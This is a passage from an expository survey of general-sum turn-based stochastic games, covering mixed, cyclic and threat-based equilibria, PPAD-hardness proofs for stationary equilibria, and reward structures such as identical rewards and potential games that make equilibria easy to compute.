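*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) gives a more recent proof, using Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself has a fixed point. The map increases the probability of every action that is worth more than the state's current payoff, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At an equilibrium no action has a gain, so the map leaves the probabilities unchanged.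 Conversely, if some action has a gain, at least one action in use has none, because the current payoff is an average of the values of the actions in use. The rescaling lowers that action's probability, so the profile isn't a fixed point.

Unlike Banach's theorem, neither of these theorems limits the number of fixed points or gives a quick way to find one.

### A turn-based game that requires mixing

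Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), showed that mixing can be unavoidable in a turn-based game with two states, two actions at each state and a discount factor of γ = 3/4.

| State | Owner | Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
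| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 wants play to reach state 2 and player 2 to keep it there. Player 2 earns 3 each time player 1 sends, so player 2 may want to send play back to earn it again. The table below gives the payoffs of all four pure stationary profiles, with player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs from state 1 | Payoffs from state 2 | Who gains by switching |
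|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep | 4, 0 | 12, 4 | Player 1, to "send" (worth 9, not 4) |
| send, keep | 9, 6 | 12, 4 | Player 2, to "send" (4.5, not 4) |
| send, send | 0, 6.9 | 0, 5.1 | Player 1, to "keep" (1, not 0) |
| keep, send | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | Player 2, to "keep" (1, not 0) |

The switch in each row leads to the next row, and the switch in the last row leads back to the first. No pure stationary profile is an equilibrium from every state.

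To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose that player 2 sends with probability q on every visit to state 2. Always keeping gives player 1 a payoff of 4 from state 1. Under that strategy, player 1's payoff W from state 2 satisfies W = (1−q)(3 + 3W/4) + q·3, so W = 12/(1+3q). Sending then gives player 1 a payoff of 3W/4 = 9/(1+3q), which is more than 4 exactly when q is below 5/12.

If player 1 sends with probability p, always keeping gives player 2 a payoff of 4 from state 2 and 24p/(1+3p) from state 1. Sending is therefore worth 18p/(1+3p), which is more than 4 exactly when p is above 2/3.

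If q were below 5/12, player 1 would always send, and player 2 would then always send too. If q were above 5/12, player 1 would always keep, and player 2 would then always keep too. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q must be 5/12. Player 2 mixes only when indifferent, so p must be 2/3. This is the only stationary equilibrium from every state, and its payoffs are (4, 16/3) from state 1 and (16/3, 4) from state 2.

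Two of the pure profiles are equilibria if the starting state is fixed. "Keep, send" is an equilibrium from state 1, because play never reaches state 2 and player 2's threat to send deters player 1 from leaving. "Keep, keep" is an equilibrium from state 2, where player 1 never gets to move.

Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that the players need to randomise, because players usually randomise to bluff. In this game, player 2 always knows what player 1 has just done. The players need to randomise because each player's best choice depends on how the other will act on later visits, and if both make the same choice on every visit, at least one of them would do better by switching.

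### What fails compared with the zero-sum case

In a zero-sum game, two actions that are worth the same to Max are also worth the same to Min, so ties are harmless. At the mixed equilibrium above, both actions at state 1 are worth 4 to player 1, but "send" is worth 6 to player 2 and "keep" only 4. While player 2's strategy is fixed, player 1 can choose p to give player 2 any payoff between 4 and 6 without changing its own, but only p = 2/3, which gives 16/3, keeps player 2 willing to mix. Each player's equilibrium probability therefore depends on the other player's rewards.

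Ties also stop the Shapley operator from being a contraction. If the guess equals the equilibrium payoffs except that player 1's estimate for state 2 is slightly above 16/3, player 1 sends, and the update gives player 2 a payoff of 6 at state 1. If that estimate is slightly below 16/3, player 1 keeps, and player 2 gets 4. Two almost equal guesses therefore produce payoffs that differ by 2. Hansen and Nie handle this jump by letting the update return any number in the interval between the two payoffs when the owner of the state is indifferent. This makes the operator suitable for a fixed-point theorem like Kakutani's, but not for Banach's.

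An equilibrium payoff is no longer guaranteed either, because one player's mistakes need not benefit the other. In the two-state game, player 1's equilibrium payoff from state 2 is 16/3, but player 2 can hold player 1 to 3 by always sending, though this would also make player 2 worse off.

Finally, different equilibria can have different payoffs. Consider a game in which two players alternate, and each can either pass or end the game. Whoever ends it gets 1 and the other player gets 2. With γ = 3/4, each player prefers to wait for the other to end it, since 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 is more than 1. There are two pure stationary equilibria:

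- Player 1 ends the game and player 2 passes. If player 1 moves first, the payoffs are (1, 2).
- Player 1 passes and player 2 ends the game. If player 1 moves first, the payoffs are (1.5, 0.75).

Unlike optimal strategies in a zero-sum game, these strategies are not interchangeable. If each player uses the strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, both pass forever and get nothing.

### Action values don't determine the equilibrium

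In a zero-sum turn-based game, the action values are enough to find optimal strategies. Many learning algorithms for general-sum games also store only action values, but Zinkevich and colleagues proved that these are not always enough to find an equilibrium. They studied games with two states, no chance moves and no pure stationary equilibrium, and showed that for every such game, another has the same equilibrium action values but a different equilibrium.

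Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, give a whole family of examples. Add a number x to player 1's reward for sending and to player 1's reward when player 2 keeps. For x = 1, these rewards become 1 and 4. Player 2 must now send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12, and player 1's payoff from state 2 is 4 instead of 16/3. The action values are the same in both games:

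| Action | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| keep at state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| send at state 1 | 4 | 6 |
| keep at state 2 | 7 | 4 |
| send at state 2 | 3 | 4 |

Sending gives a higher reward, which exactly offsets the lower payoff that follows. An algorithm given only this table can determine that both players are indifferent, but not how they should mix.

The payoffs from the states supply the missing information. If player 1's payoff from state 2 is 16/3, then 7(1−q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12. If the payoff is 4, then q = 3/4. Hansen and Nie show that in any two-player turn-based game, linear programming can compute an equilibrium from its state payoffs. Finding those payoffs is itself a hard computational problem.

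### Pure equilibria that run in a cycle

Value iteration can still be used for general-sum games. In each round, the owner of each state picks their best action under the current estimates, and both players' estimates are updated. In the two-state game, estimates that start at 0 never converge, but after a few rounds the choices repeat every five rounds. These choices form a pure equilibrium if the players use a clock to follow them in order.

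Since round k solves the game with k steps left, a later round describes an earlier moment of play, and the players have to run through the choices in reverse:

| Step | Player 1 at state 1 | Player 2 at state 2 | Payoffs from state 1 | Payoffs from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | send | 6.12, 4.66 | 5.12, 4.66 |
| 2 | send | send | 6.82, 6.21 | 4.57, 4.71 |
| 3 | send | keep | 6.10, 6.28 | 9.10, 4.28 |
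| 4 | keep | keep | 5.19, 2.62 | 8.13, 4.37 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 5.59, 3.49 | 6.84, 4.49 |

After step 5 the players return to step 1. The reader can check each action against the payoffs in the next row. The values of the two actions are closest at step 4, where player 1 gets 1 + 3/4 × 5.59 = 5.19 by keeping and 3/4 × 6.84 = 5.13 by sending. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a profile a cyclic equilibrium. They prove that value iteration finds one after finitely many rounds in every game of the kind they study, and that its estimates never converge to the payoffs of the stationary equilibrium.

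Cycles can be very long when γ is close to 1. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) studies the pass-or-end game with the signs of player 2's rewards changed. The payoffs are (1, −2) if player 1 ends the game and (2, −1) if player 2 ends it. Player 2 would now prefer the game never to end, but would rather end it than let player 1 do so. For γ above 1/2, the game has no pure stationary equilibrium. The pure cycle has 4 steps for γ = 2/3, 8 for γ = 0.9 and 693,149 for γ = 0.999999. During nearly all of the longest cycle, both players pass. Player 1 waits as long as the 2 it gets when player 2 ends the game, discounted over the remaining wait, is more than the 1 available now. At that γ, discounting takes about 693,000 steps to halve a payoff.

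Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random turn-based games without chance, with two to five states and up to ten actions per state. Nearly half of the games in which it failed to converge to a stationary equilibrium had no pure stationary equilibrium. The others had one, but value iteration did not find it. Value iteration found a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games. In 2005, Greenwald and colleagues left open whether every turn-based game has a pure cyclic equilibrium.

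### Pure equilibria that rely on threats

Players who remember what others have done can also use threats. *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes* (Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997) uses the zero-sum theorem to build a pure equilibrium for any number of players. For each player i, the construction uses a zero-sum game in which i maximises their own payoff and the others cooperate to minimise it. Both sides of this game have pure stationary optimal strategies. In the equilibrium, every player follows the optimal strategy from their own game until somebody deviates. From then on, the others play their minimising strategies against the first player to deviate.

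The proof is for long-run averages, but the argument also works with discounting. Let vᵢ be the value of player i's zero-sum game. Player i's strategy guarantees at least vᵢ from every state. If i plays a different action, the others notice, because a pure strategy prescribes a single action at each move. They then limit i's payoff to at most vᵢ from the next state on. By the optimality equations, no action followed by vᵢ is worth more than vᵢ at the current state, so i gains nothing by deviating.

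In the two-state game, player 1 can guarantee 4 from state 1 and 3 from state 2, and player 2 can guarantee 0 and 4, each by always keeping. The stationary profile "keep, keep" is not an equilibrium because player 1 gains by sending. Now add a threat that if player 1 ever sends, player 2 will send play straight back every time. Sending is then worth only 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 to player 1, less than the 4 from keeping. With this threat, the profile is an equilibrium from both states, and player 2 has to remember only whether player 1 has ever sent.

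With more than two players, the punishment works only because it is pure. Thuijsman and Raghavan give a three-player game with simultaneous moves in which player 1 can guarantee only 1/2, but the other two can't hold player 1 below 3/4 when they randomise independently. To hold player 1 to 1/2, they would have to coordinate their random choices, which isn't necessary when the punishment is pure.

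Threats matter even more without discounting, where Fink's theorem no longer holds. Suppose that the payoffs (1, −2) and (2, −1) in the modified pass-or-end game are long-run averages. If player 2 ends the game with any positive probability on each turn, player 1 does best to pass forever and collect 2. But if player 1 always passes, player 2 does best never to end the game. Player 1 then does better by ending it, and so player 2 does better by ending it first. So no stationary profile is an equilibrium, even with mixing. Thuijsman and Raghavan also present a two-player turn-based game without even an approximate stationary equilibrium. In both games, their construction gives a pure equilibrium with memory.

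### Threats that players would carry out

These punishments may hurt the players who carry them out. If player 1 sends in the two-state game, player 2 is supposed to send play back, after which player 1 keeps it forever and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 could get 4 by keeping instead, so player 1 has reason to doubt the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it is a profile that remains an equilibrium after every history, including those in which a player has deviated.

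Pure subgame-perfect equilibria exist in every discounted turn-based game with finitely many states and actions. *Pure subgame-perfect equilibria in free transition games* (Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to a 1983 result, which appears again in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008). The proof cuts the game off after k steps and solves it backwards, which gives a pure choice for each state and step. As k grows, some combination of choices for the first step must recur for infinitely many cut-offs. Among those cut-offs, some combination for the second step must also recur infinitely often, and so on. The recurring choices form strategies that depend only on the state and the step number. Nobody can gain by deviating from them, because the steps beyond a distant cut-off contribute almost nothing to the payoff.

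The five-step cycle is an example, because every choice in it is optimal at every state and step. It can also serve as a credible threat. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, but if player 2 ever sends, both players switch to the cycle, starting at step 4. For player 2, sending is then worth 3/4 × 2.62 = 1.96 and keeping is worth 4. For player 1, sending is worth 9 and keeping once is worth 7.75, so neither player gains by deviating. This equilibrium is pure and subgame-perfect, and it gives the players (9, 6) from state 1, while the only stationary equilibrium gives them (4, 5.33).

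Kuipers and colleagues study undiscounted games in which the player whose turn it is can end the game or hand the turn to anyone. If nobody ever ends it, everyone gets 0. In one example with three players, the payoffs depend on who ends the game:

| Who ends the game | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

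This game has no stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 1 is the one most likely to end the game. Player 3 then prefers handing the turn to player 1 over ending the game, so player 3 never ends it. Player 2 therefore cannot get 4 and ends the game to get 2. But then player 1 does better by handing the turn to player 2 and collecting 4 than by ending the game, which contradicts the assumption.

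A pure equilibrium with memory solves the problem by always treating one player as the scapegoat. The player whose turn it is ends the game if they are the scapegoat or if ending it gives the scapegoat 1. Otherwise, they pass the turn to the player who can give the scapegoat 1 by ending the game. Anyone who breaks these rules becomes the new scapegoat. A player who follows the rules on their turn gets 2 or 4, and a player who breaks them gets at most 2, so punishing the scapegoat is in each player's own interest.

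## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium in a general-sum turn-based game?

Fink's theorem guarantees that every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but its proof gives no efficient way to find one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and theorems from 2022 make it unlikely that one exists, even for finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with γ = 1/2. The difficulty comes from requiring the same choice on every visit to a state. If strategies may depend on time or on past play, equilibria are easy to compute.

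### Searching for the end of a line

The 2022 theorems concern a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its defining problem uses a directed graph in which every point has at most one arrow in and at most one out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The points are strings of k bits, so there can be 2ᵏ of them, too many to list. The input instead contains two small circuits that compute the next and previous points from the current one. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist because a finite line has two.

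A search problem is in PPAD if it reduces to this one in polynomial time. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if both hold.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem has a proof of this kind. We cut the region into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction in which the map moves it. Neighbouring cells link up into lines when the face they share has all the labels but one. A line that starts at the boundary of the region must end in a cell with all the labels, and if the cells are small enough, the map barely moves the points there. For a game with 100 states and two actions at each, cutting each coordinate into ten slices gives 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

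Following a line can take exponentially many steps, and an algorithm that only queries the two circuits provably can't avoid this. An algorithm that also uses the circuits' internal structure might, but nobody has found one. Proving that none exists would also prove that P and NP differ, so the evidence that none exists is indirect. Decades of attempts to find one have failed, and some results derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions.

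### What matrix games contribute

Repeating a matrix game forever gives a stochastic game with one state. In a stationary equilibrium of the repeated game, the players play an equilibrium of the matrix game in every round. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding an equilibrium of a matrix game is PPAD-complete, even with two players. So finding a stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game is PPAD-hard when players move simultaneously.

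Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that the problem is also in PPAD, for any number of players, if 1/(1−γ) and the required precision grow at most polynomially with the size of the game. They used the map described in the previous section, which increases the probability of every action that is worth more than the current payoff. Their proof needs two facts:

- Small changes in the strategies cause only moderate changes in the output. With two actions at each state, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 3/4, changing every probability by at most δ changes the output by at most 257δ.
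- A profile that the map barely moves is close to an equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues had claimed membership earlier, using a map based on gains in total payoff, but Jin and colleagues could not verify one step of that proof. The difficulty is that total payoffs are not linear in the probabilities. In the two-state game, if player 2 always keeps, player 1's payoff from state 1 is 4, 8 and 9 when player 1 sends with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. Jin and colleagues showed that when a player changes the probabilities at a single state, the payoff still moves in one direction, at a rate within fixed bounds, which was enough for a second proof.

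The hardness of matrix games doesn't carry over to turn-based games, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. A turn-based game with one state is trivial, because the player who controls that state just picks the best action. Jin and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria of turn-based games with any fixed number of states. It tries every combination of payoffs on a fine grid and uses linear programming to look for strategies that fit each one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, so a hardness proof has to use games with many states.

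### The theorems of 2022

Two groups independently found such proofs. Jin and colleagues showed that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in turn-based games for any fixed γ of at least 1/2. The games in their proof have many players, each of whom controls a single state and receives non-zero rewards in at most four states.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved it for two players and γ = 1/2. There is a fixed ε > 0 for which it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary profile where neither player can gain more than ε from any state. (This ε applies to payoffs multiplied by 1−γ, which puts them on the same scale as the rewards.)

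A weaker requirement is that no player gains more than ε by deviating, on average over the starting states. If play is equally likely to start in any of S states, an average gain of at most c/S means a gain of at most c from each state, so the weaker problem is PPAD-hard at accuracy c/S. At a fixed accuracy, the proof fails because a small fraction of the states could violate the equilibrium condition badly. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that the problem is still hard at fixed accuracy under the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, which concerns circuits where a small fraction of the gates may fail.

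OpenAI has since announced a proof of a stronger version of this conjecture, according to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), though that paper still treats the conjecture as an assumption. The proof is in a preprint of September 25, 2026, which *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites as *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*. If the proof is correct, the hardness at fixed accuracy no longer depends on a conjecture.

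Daskalakis and colleagues were mainly interested in coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player which action to play, as a traffic light does for two drivers. The arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding, before hearing the instruction, to ignore the mediator while the others obey. In a matrix game, these conditions are linear in the probabilities of the combinations, so linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly.

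Relaxing Nash equilibrium to coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't make stationary equilibria of stochastic games easier to compute. In a turn-based game only one player acts at each state, so a mediator has nothing to coordinate, and every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard in turn-based games, and also in games with simultaneous moves, which include turn-based games as a special case.

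### How states can act as arithmetic gates

All these hardness proofs start from a circuit whose gates may feed into each other in loops. Aviad Rubinstein proved that it is PPAD-hard to find values for the wires that approximately satisfy every gate. The proofs then build a game whose equilibria encode such values. A state with actions 0 and 1 represents a number, the probability that the state's owner plays 1.

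In the construction of Daskalakis and colleagues, player 1 owns the states that store numbers and player 2 owns helper states. Suppose state C should store the average of the numbers at A and B. The gate needs one helper state H and the following rules:

- At H, player 2 can move to C, or to A or B with probability 1/2 each. Player 2 then gets a reward if player 1 plays 1 at the state they reach.
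- At C, player 1 can play 1, which ends the game, or play 0, which leads to H. At H, player 1 gains if player 2 moves to C and loses the same amount if player 2 moves to A or B.

If C's number is above the average, player 2 moves from H to C. Player 1 then gains by going to H and always plays 0 at C, so C's number is 0, which is not above the average. If C's number is below the average, player 2 moves to A or B. Player 1 then avoids H and always plays 1, so C's number is 1, which is not below the average. So in equilibrium, C's number must equal the average. Changing the rewards and transition probabilities gives other weighted sums, and a similar gate compares two numbers.

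The argument assumes that later payoffs are too small to matter. Jin and colleagues ensure this with long chains of idle states between gates. For γ = 1/2 and an accuracy of 0.01, a chain has 37 states.

The construction is harder with two players, because two gates that use the same number may require different rewards at that number's state. With five players, one can assign the helpers so that such conflicts never arise. For two players, Daskalakis and colleagues first had to rewrite the circuit.

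Turn-taking doesn't prevent any of this. In a turn-based game, each player's best choice depends on what the other will do at the next state, whereas in a matrix game it depends on what the other is doing at the same moment. Because the strategies are stationary, that future choice has the same probabilities on every visit, so each player has to reply to the other's probabilities just as in a matrix game.

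### A simpler proof with logic gates

Hansen and Nie simplified the proof in October 2025. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem introduced by Deligkas and colleagues, in which every wire has the value 0, 1 or "unclear". A NOT gate must reverse a clear input, and an OR gate must give 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. A PURIFY gate has two outputs, which must both copy a clear input. If the input is unclear, at least one output must still be clear.

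Each wire becomes a state with actions 0 and 1. A probability of at most 0.049 for action 1 counts as 0, a probability of at least 0.931 counts as 1, and values in between are unclear. Whenever a player plays 1, the other player gets a reward of 1. A wire's owner therefore earns nothing at that state and cares only about what follows. This is either a fixed reward and the end of the game, or a state of the other player. The table lists fixed rewards that work for γ = 1/2.

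| State | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| output of NOT | the input's state | a reward of 0.6 |
| output of OR | a reward of 0.43 | either input's state, probability 1/2 each |
| first output of PURIFY | a reward of 0.88 | the input's state |
| second output of PURIFY | a reward of 0.44 | the input's state |

In the NOT gate, let p be the probability of action 1 at the input. The output's owner chooses between a fixed reward of 0.3 and moving to the input's state, which is worth p/2 plus at most 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 1/6 from later rewards. If the input is 0, moving is worth at most 0.19, so the owner takes the fixed reward and the output is 1. If the input is 1, moving is worth at least 0.46, so the owner moves and the output is 0. The two outputs of PURIFY have different fixed rewards. The first is certainly 0 when p is at most 0.49, and the second is certainly 1 when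 p is at least 0.49, so at least one output is always exactly 0 or 1.

Pure-Circuit stays hard even when the wires are split into two groups such that every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Hansen and Nie assign one group to each player, so all gates can use the same reward of 1 for the other player without conflict. The proof works for any accuracy below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, again for payoffs multiplied by 1−γ. It needs only games with at most two actions per state in which the players strictly alternate.

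A loop of gates can contain a contradiction. Suppose v must be the opposite of u, while u must copy v, and the copy gate uses a fixed reward of 0.6, as the NOT gate does. No clear values satisfy both gates. In the game's only stationary equilibrium, player 1 plays 1 at v with probability 0.53 and player 2 plays 1 at u with probability 0.52. Both values are unclear, which Pure-Circuit allows. The players are forced to mix, as in the two-state game.

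### Exact equilibria and the number of players

Jin and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD. Hansen and Nie proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is also in PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete.

Their proof uses a result by Etessami and Yannakakis that PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a circuit that only adds, takes maxima and minima, and multiplies by constants. Hansen and Nie update only the payoffs, because updating the strategies as well would require multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown payoffs. Where a player is tied between actions, the circuit picks a number from the interval described in the previous section, which takes no such products, and linear programming then recovers the probabilities. Fixed points of these circuits solve linear equations, so a circuit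 with rational constants has a rational fixed point. Every two-player turn-based game with rational data therefore has a rational stationary equilibrium. In the two-state game, for example, the equilibrium probabilities are 2/3 and 5/12.

With three players, one player's probabilities determine the payoffs of two others at once, so choosing the two payoffs separately no longer works. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. A version with smaller numbers shows how this happens. Three players take turns in a circle, with γ = 1/2, and each can pass or end the game. Whoever ends it gets 1, the player who moved just before gets 4, and the third player gets 0. In equilibrium, everyone passes with the same probability x and is indifferent between passing and ending the game for 1. Passing gives

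- 4, discounted once, if the next player ends the game, which has probability 1 − x,
- 0 if the player after that ends it,
- 1, discounted three times, if both pass, which has probability x².

So 2(1 − x) + x²/8 = 1, or x² − 16x + 8 = 0, and x = 8 − 2√14, about 0.517.

With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether a given sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. The fourth player chooses between a fixed reward and a lottery over several three-player games of this kind. Hansen and Nie set the numbers so that the lottery is better exactly when the sum exceeds the whole number, so the fourth player's choice solves the problem. They left open the exact complexity for three or more players.

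### Strategies that depend on time

In a turn-based game that lasts H steps, backward induction finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. At the last step, each state's owner picks the action that gives them the highest reward. At each earlier step, the owner adds their expected payoff from the next step to each action's reward and picks the action with the highest total. This gives each player a pure strategy that depends only on the state and the step number.

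For a discounted game, Jin and colleagues cut play off after about

ln(1/((1−γ)ε)) / (1−γ)

steps, use backward induction up to that point, and let the players do anything afterwards. In the two-state game with γ = 3/4, payoffs lie between 0 and 12, so nobody can gain more than 12 · (3/4)ᴴ by deviating. With H = 25, that is less than 0.01.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the gates no longer form loops when choices may change over time. A choice at one step depends only on choices at later steps, so an algorithm can evaluate them one after another. In the contradictory pair from before, v is the opposite of u and u copies v. With choices that change over time, v at step t only has to be the opposite of u at step t+1, which copies v at step t+2. Player 1 can therefore play 1, 1, 0, 0 at v, repeating every four steps. A stationary strategy would have to satisfy both gates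 with a single value at v.

The number of steps grows with 1/(1−γ), so this method isn't polynomial when γ is part of the input. Using the threats from the previous section avoids this dependence. It requires solving one zero-sum turn-based game per player, which the algorithm of November 2026 does in polynomial time for every γ. This gives an exact pure equilibrium for any number of players, though not necessarily a subgame-perfect one.

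When players move simultaneously, each step of backward induction requires finding an equilibrium of a matrix game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, but finding a coarse correlated equilibrium only requires solving a linear program. Time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria are therefore easy to compute if 1/(1−γ) isn't too large.

Daskalakis and colleagues also showed how players who don't know the game can learn such an equilibrium by playing it repeatedly. The number of plays needed grows with the largest number of actions any one player has. Earlier methods that produced strategies of this simple form needed a number of plays exponential in the number of players. The new bound is polynomial but still large, since it contains the factor 1/(1−γ)¹⁰, which is ten billion for γ = 0.9.

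One may want the best correlated equilibrium, for example the one with the highest total payoff. According to *Value-Set Iteration* (2025), Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can be computed exactly and efficiently in two-player turn-based games if strategies may use memory. For stochastic games in general, finding the best stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard.

The table compares zero-sum and general-sum games when players take turns and payoffs are discounted.

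| Question | Zero-sum | General-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pure stationary equilibrium? | always | not always |
| Finding a stationary equilibrium, γ = 1/2 | strongly polynomial | PPAD-complete for two players |
| The same with γ in the input | polynomial | PPAD-complete for two players |
| Are there rational stationary equilibria if the data are rational? | always | always for two players, not always for three |
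| Finding an equilibrium when memory is allowed | polynomial | polynomial, with threats |
| Do all equilibria have the same payoffs? | yes | no |

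## Which reward structures make pure equilibria easy to find again?

The hardness proofs for general-sum games rely on setting each player's rewards freely. Restricting the rewards may guarantee that a pure stationary equilibrium exists and is easy to compute. This is true of two-player zero-sum games, where Shapley's theorem shows that one exists and the polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026 computes it. At the opposite extreme, where all players receive the same reward at every step, the problem is easier still.

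### Identical rewards

If all players in a turn-based game receive the same rewards, the game is a Markov decision process whose decisions are divided among them. This process has an optimal pure stationary strategy, which linear programming finds in polynomial time for every discount factor γ. If each player follows this strategy in the states they control, the result is a pure equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would help all of them, and the strategy is already optimal.

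For example, suppose the two players in Zinkevich and colleagues' game pool their rewards. At state 1, "keep" then gives 1 and "send" gives 3, and at state 2, "keep" gives 4 and "send" gives 0. With γ = 3/4, the optimal profile is "send, keep", which is worth 15 from state 1 and 16 from state 2. With separate rewards, player 2 would deviate from this profile.

Also, in a turn-based game with identical rewards, stationary strategies that form an equilibrium from every starting state are optimal, because their payoffs solve the optimality equations, which have only one solution. This can fail when players move simultaneously. If two players each get 2 when both choose left, 1 when both choose right and 0 otherwise, always choosing right is an equilibrium, although both would prefer always choosing left.

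### Rewards only at a player's own state

Jin and colleagues found an easy class in which the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed. A turn-based game belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

- Each player controls exactly one state.
- Each player's reward is 0 at every state except their own.
- Either all rewards of all players are at least 0, or all of them are at most 0.

The number of players, the transition probabilities and γ can be anything. Every such game has a pure stationary equilibrium.

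Suppose first that all rewards are positive. A player wants a high reward at their own state and a quick return to it. With the other players' strategies fixed, let c be the expected discount until the return, where a return after k steps counts as γᵏ and no return counts as 0. An action with reward r gives the payoff v = r + cv, so v = r/(1−c).

In one example, three players control one state each, every action earns the player who takes it a reward of 1, and γ = 1/2. Each player can move to either of the other two states. If play follows the loop 1→2→3→1, it returns to each player's state every three steps, so each player gets 1/(1−1/8) = 8/7. If player 1 moves to state 3 instead, the loop shortens to 1→3→1, and players 1 and 3 get 4/3. Player 2 gets 1 because play never returns to state 2. No player can gain by switching again, so this is an equilibrium.

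Player 1's switch helped one of the other players and hurt another, so a switch has no predictable effect on their payoffs. As in Jin and colleagues' PPAD proof, a player's own payoff moves in only one direction as the player shifts probability from one action to another, because the numerator and denominator of r/(1−c) both change linearly. Mixing two actions is therefore never better for the player than using the better one alone.

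Existence follows from a single score that all players' improvements raise. When transitions are deterministic, let D be the product of 1 − γˡ over all loops in the current profile, where l is the length of the loop. (In general, D is the determinant of the matrix I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities.) Player i's payoff is then

rᵢ · Eᵢ / D,

where Eᵢ depends only on the other players' strategies. The score is the product of all players' current rewards, divided by D. When player i switches, the other rewards and Eᵢ stay the same, so the payoff and the score change by the same factor. In the example, player 1's payoff and the score both rise from 8/7 to 4/3.

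Every improving switch therefore raises the score, so no profile can recur and the switching must stop at a pure equilibrium. If all rewards are negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed. Each player then wants to return as late as possible, and the three-step loop in the example becomes an equilibrium. Games with such a shared score are called potential games.

The algorithm is a form of strategy iteration. For non-negative rewards of at most 1 and a target accuracy ε, it works as follows:

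1. Raise every reward at a player's own state that is below (1−γ)ε/2 to that level, which changes no payoff by more than ε/2.
2. Start from any pure profile.
3. If some player can gain at least ε/2 by changing their action, make that switch and repeat this step.
4. Otherwise stop. Nobody can gain more than ε in the original game.

Step 1 keeps the score away from 0, so its logarithm can only take values in a limited range, and each switch raises it by at least log(1 + (1−γ)ε/2). The total running time is on the order of

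(n⁴m / ((1−γ)ε)) · log(1/((1−γ)²ε)).

With 50 players, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm makes at most about 1.05 million switches, while the game has about 10¹⁵ pure profiles. The algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium, and the bound on switches is not polynomial when γ is part of the input.

Exact equilibria are easy to find if, in addition, transitions are deterministic and a player's reward doesn't depend on the action. With positive rewards, the algorithm finds the shortest loop in the graph of possible moves, fixes the choices of the players on it, deletes their other moves and repeats. Players on a later loop can't gain by moving to an earlier one, because play would never return to them. With negative rewards, players switch one at a time to longer loops or to paths that never return, stopping after at most n² switches. Neither running time depends on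 γ.

Finding a good equilibrium can still be hard. If every player loses 1 at their own state, the best common outcome may be a loop through all the states. Jin and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether some pure equilibrium gives every player at least the payoff of such a loop. This amounts to deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

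The restriction to one rewarded state per player is essential. If players can also receive rewards at other players' states, finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when all rewards are non-negative and all transitions are deterministic.

### Rewards of both signs

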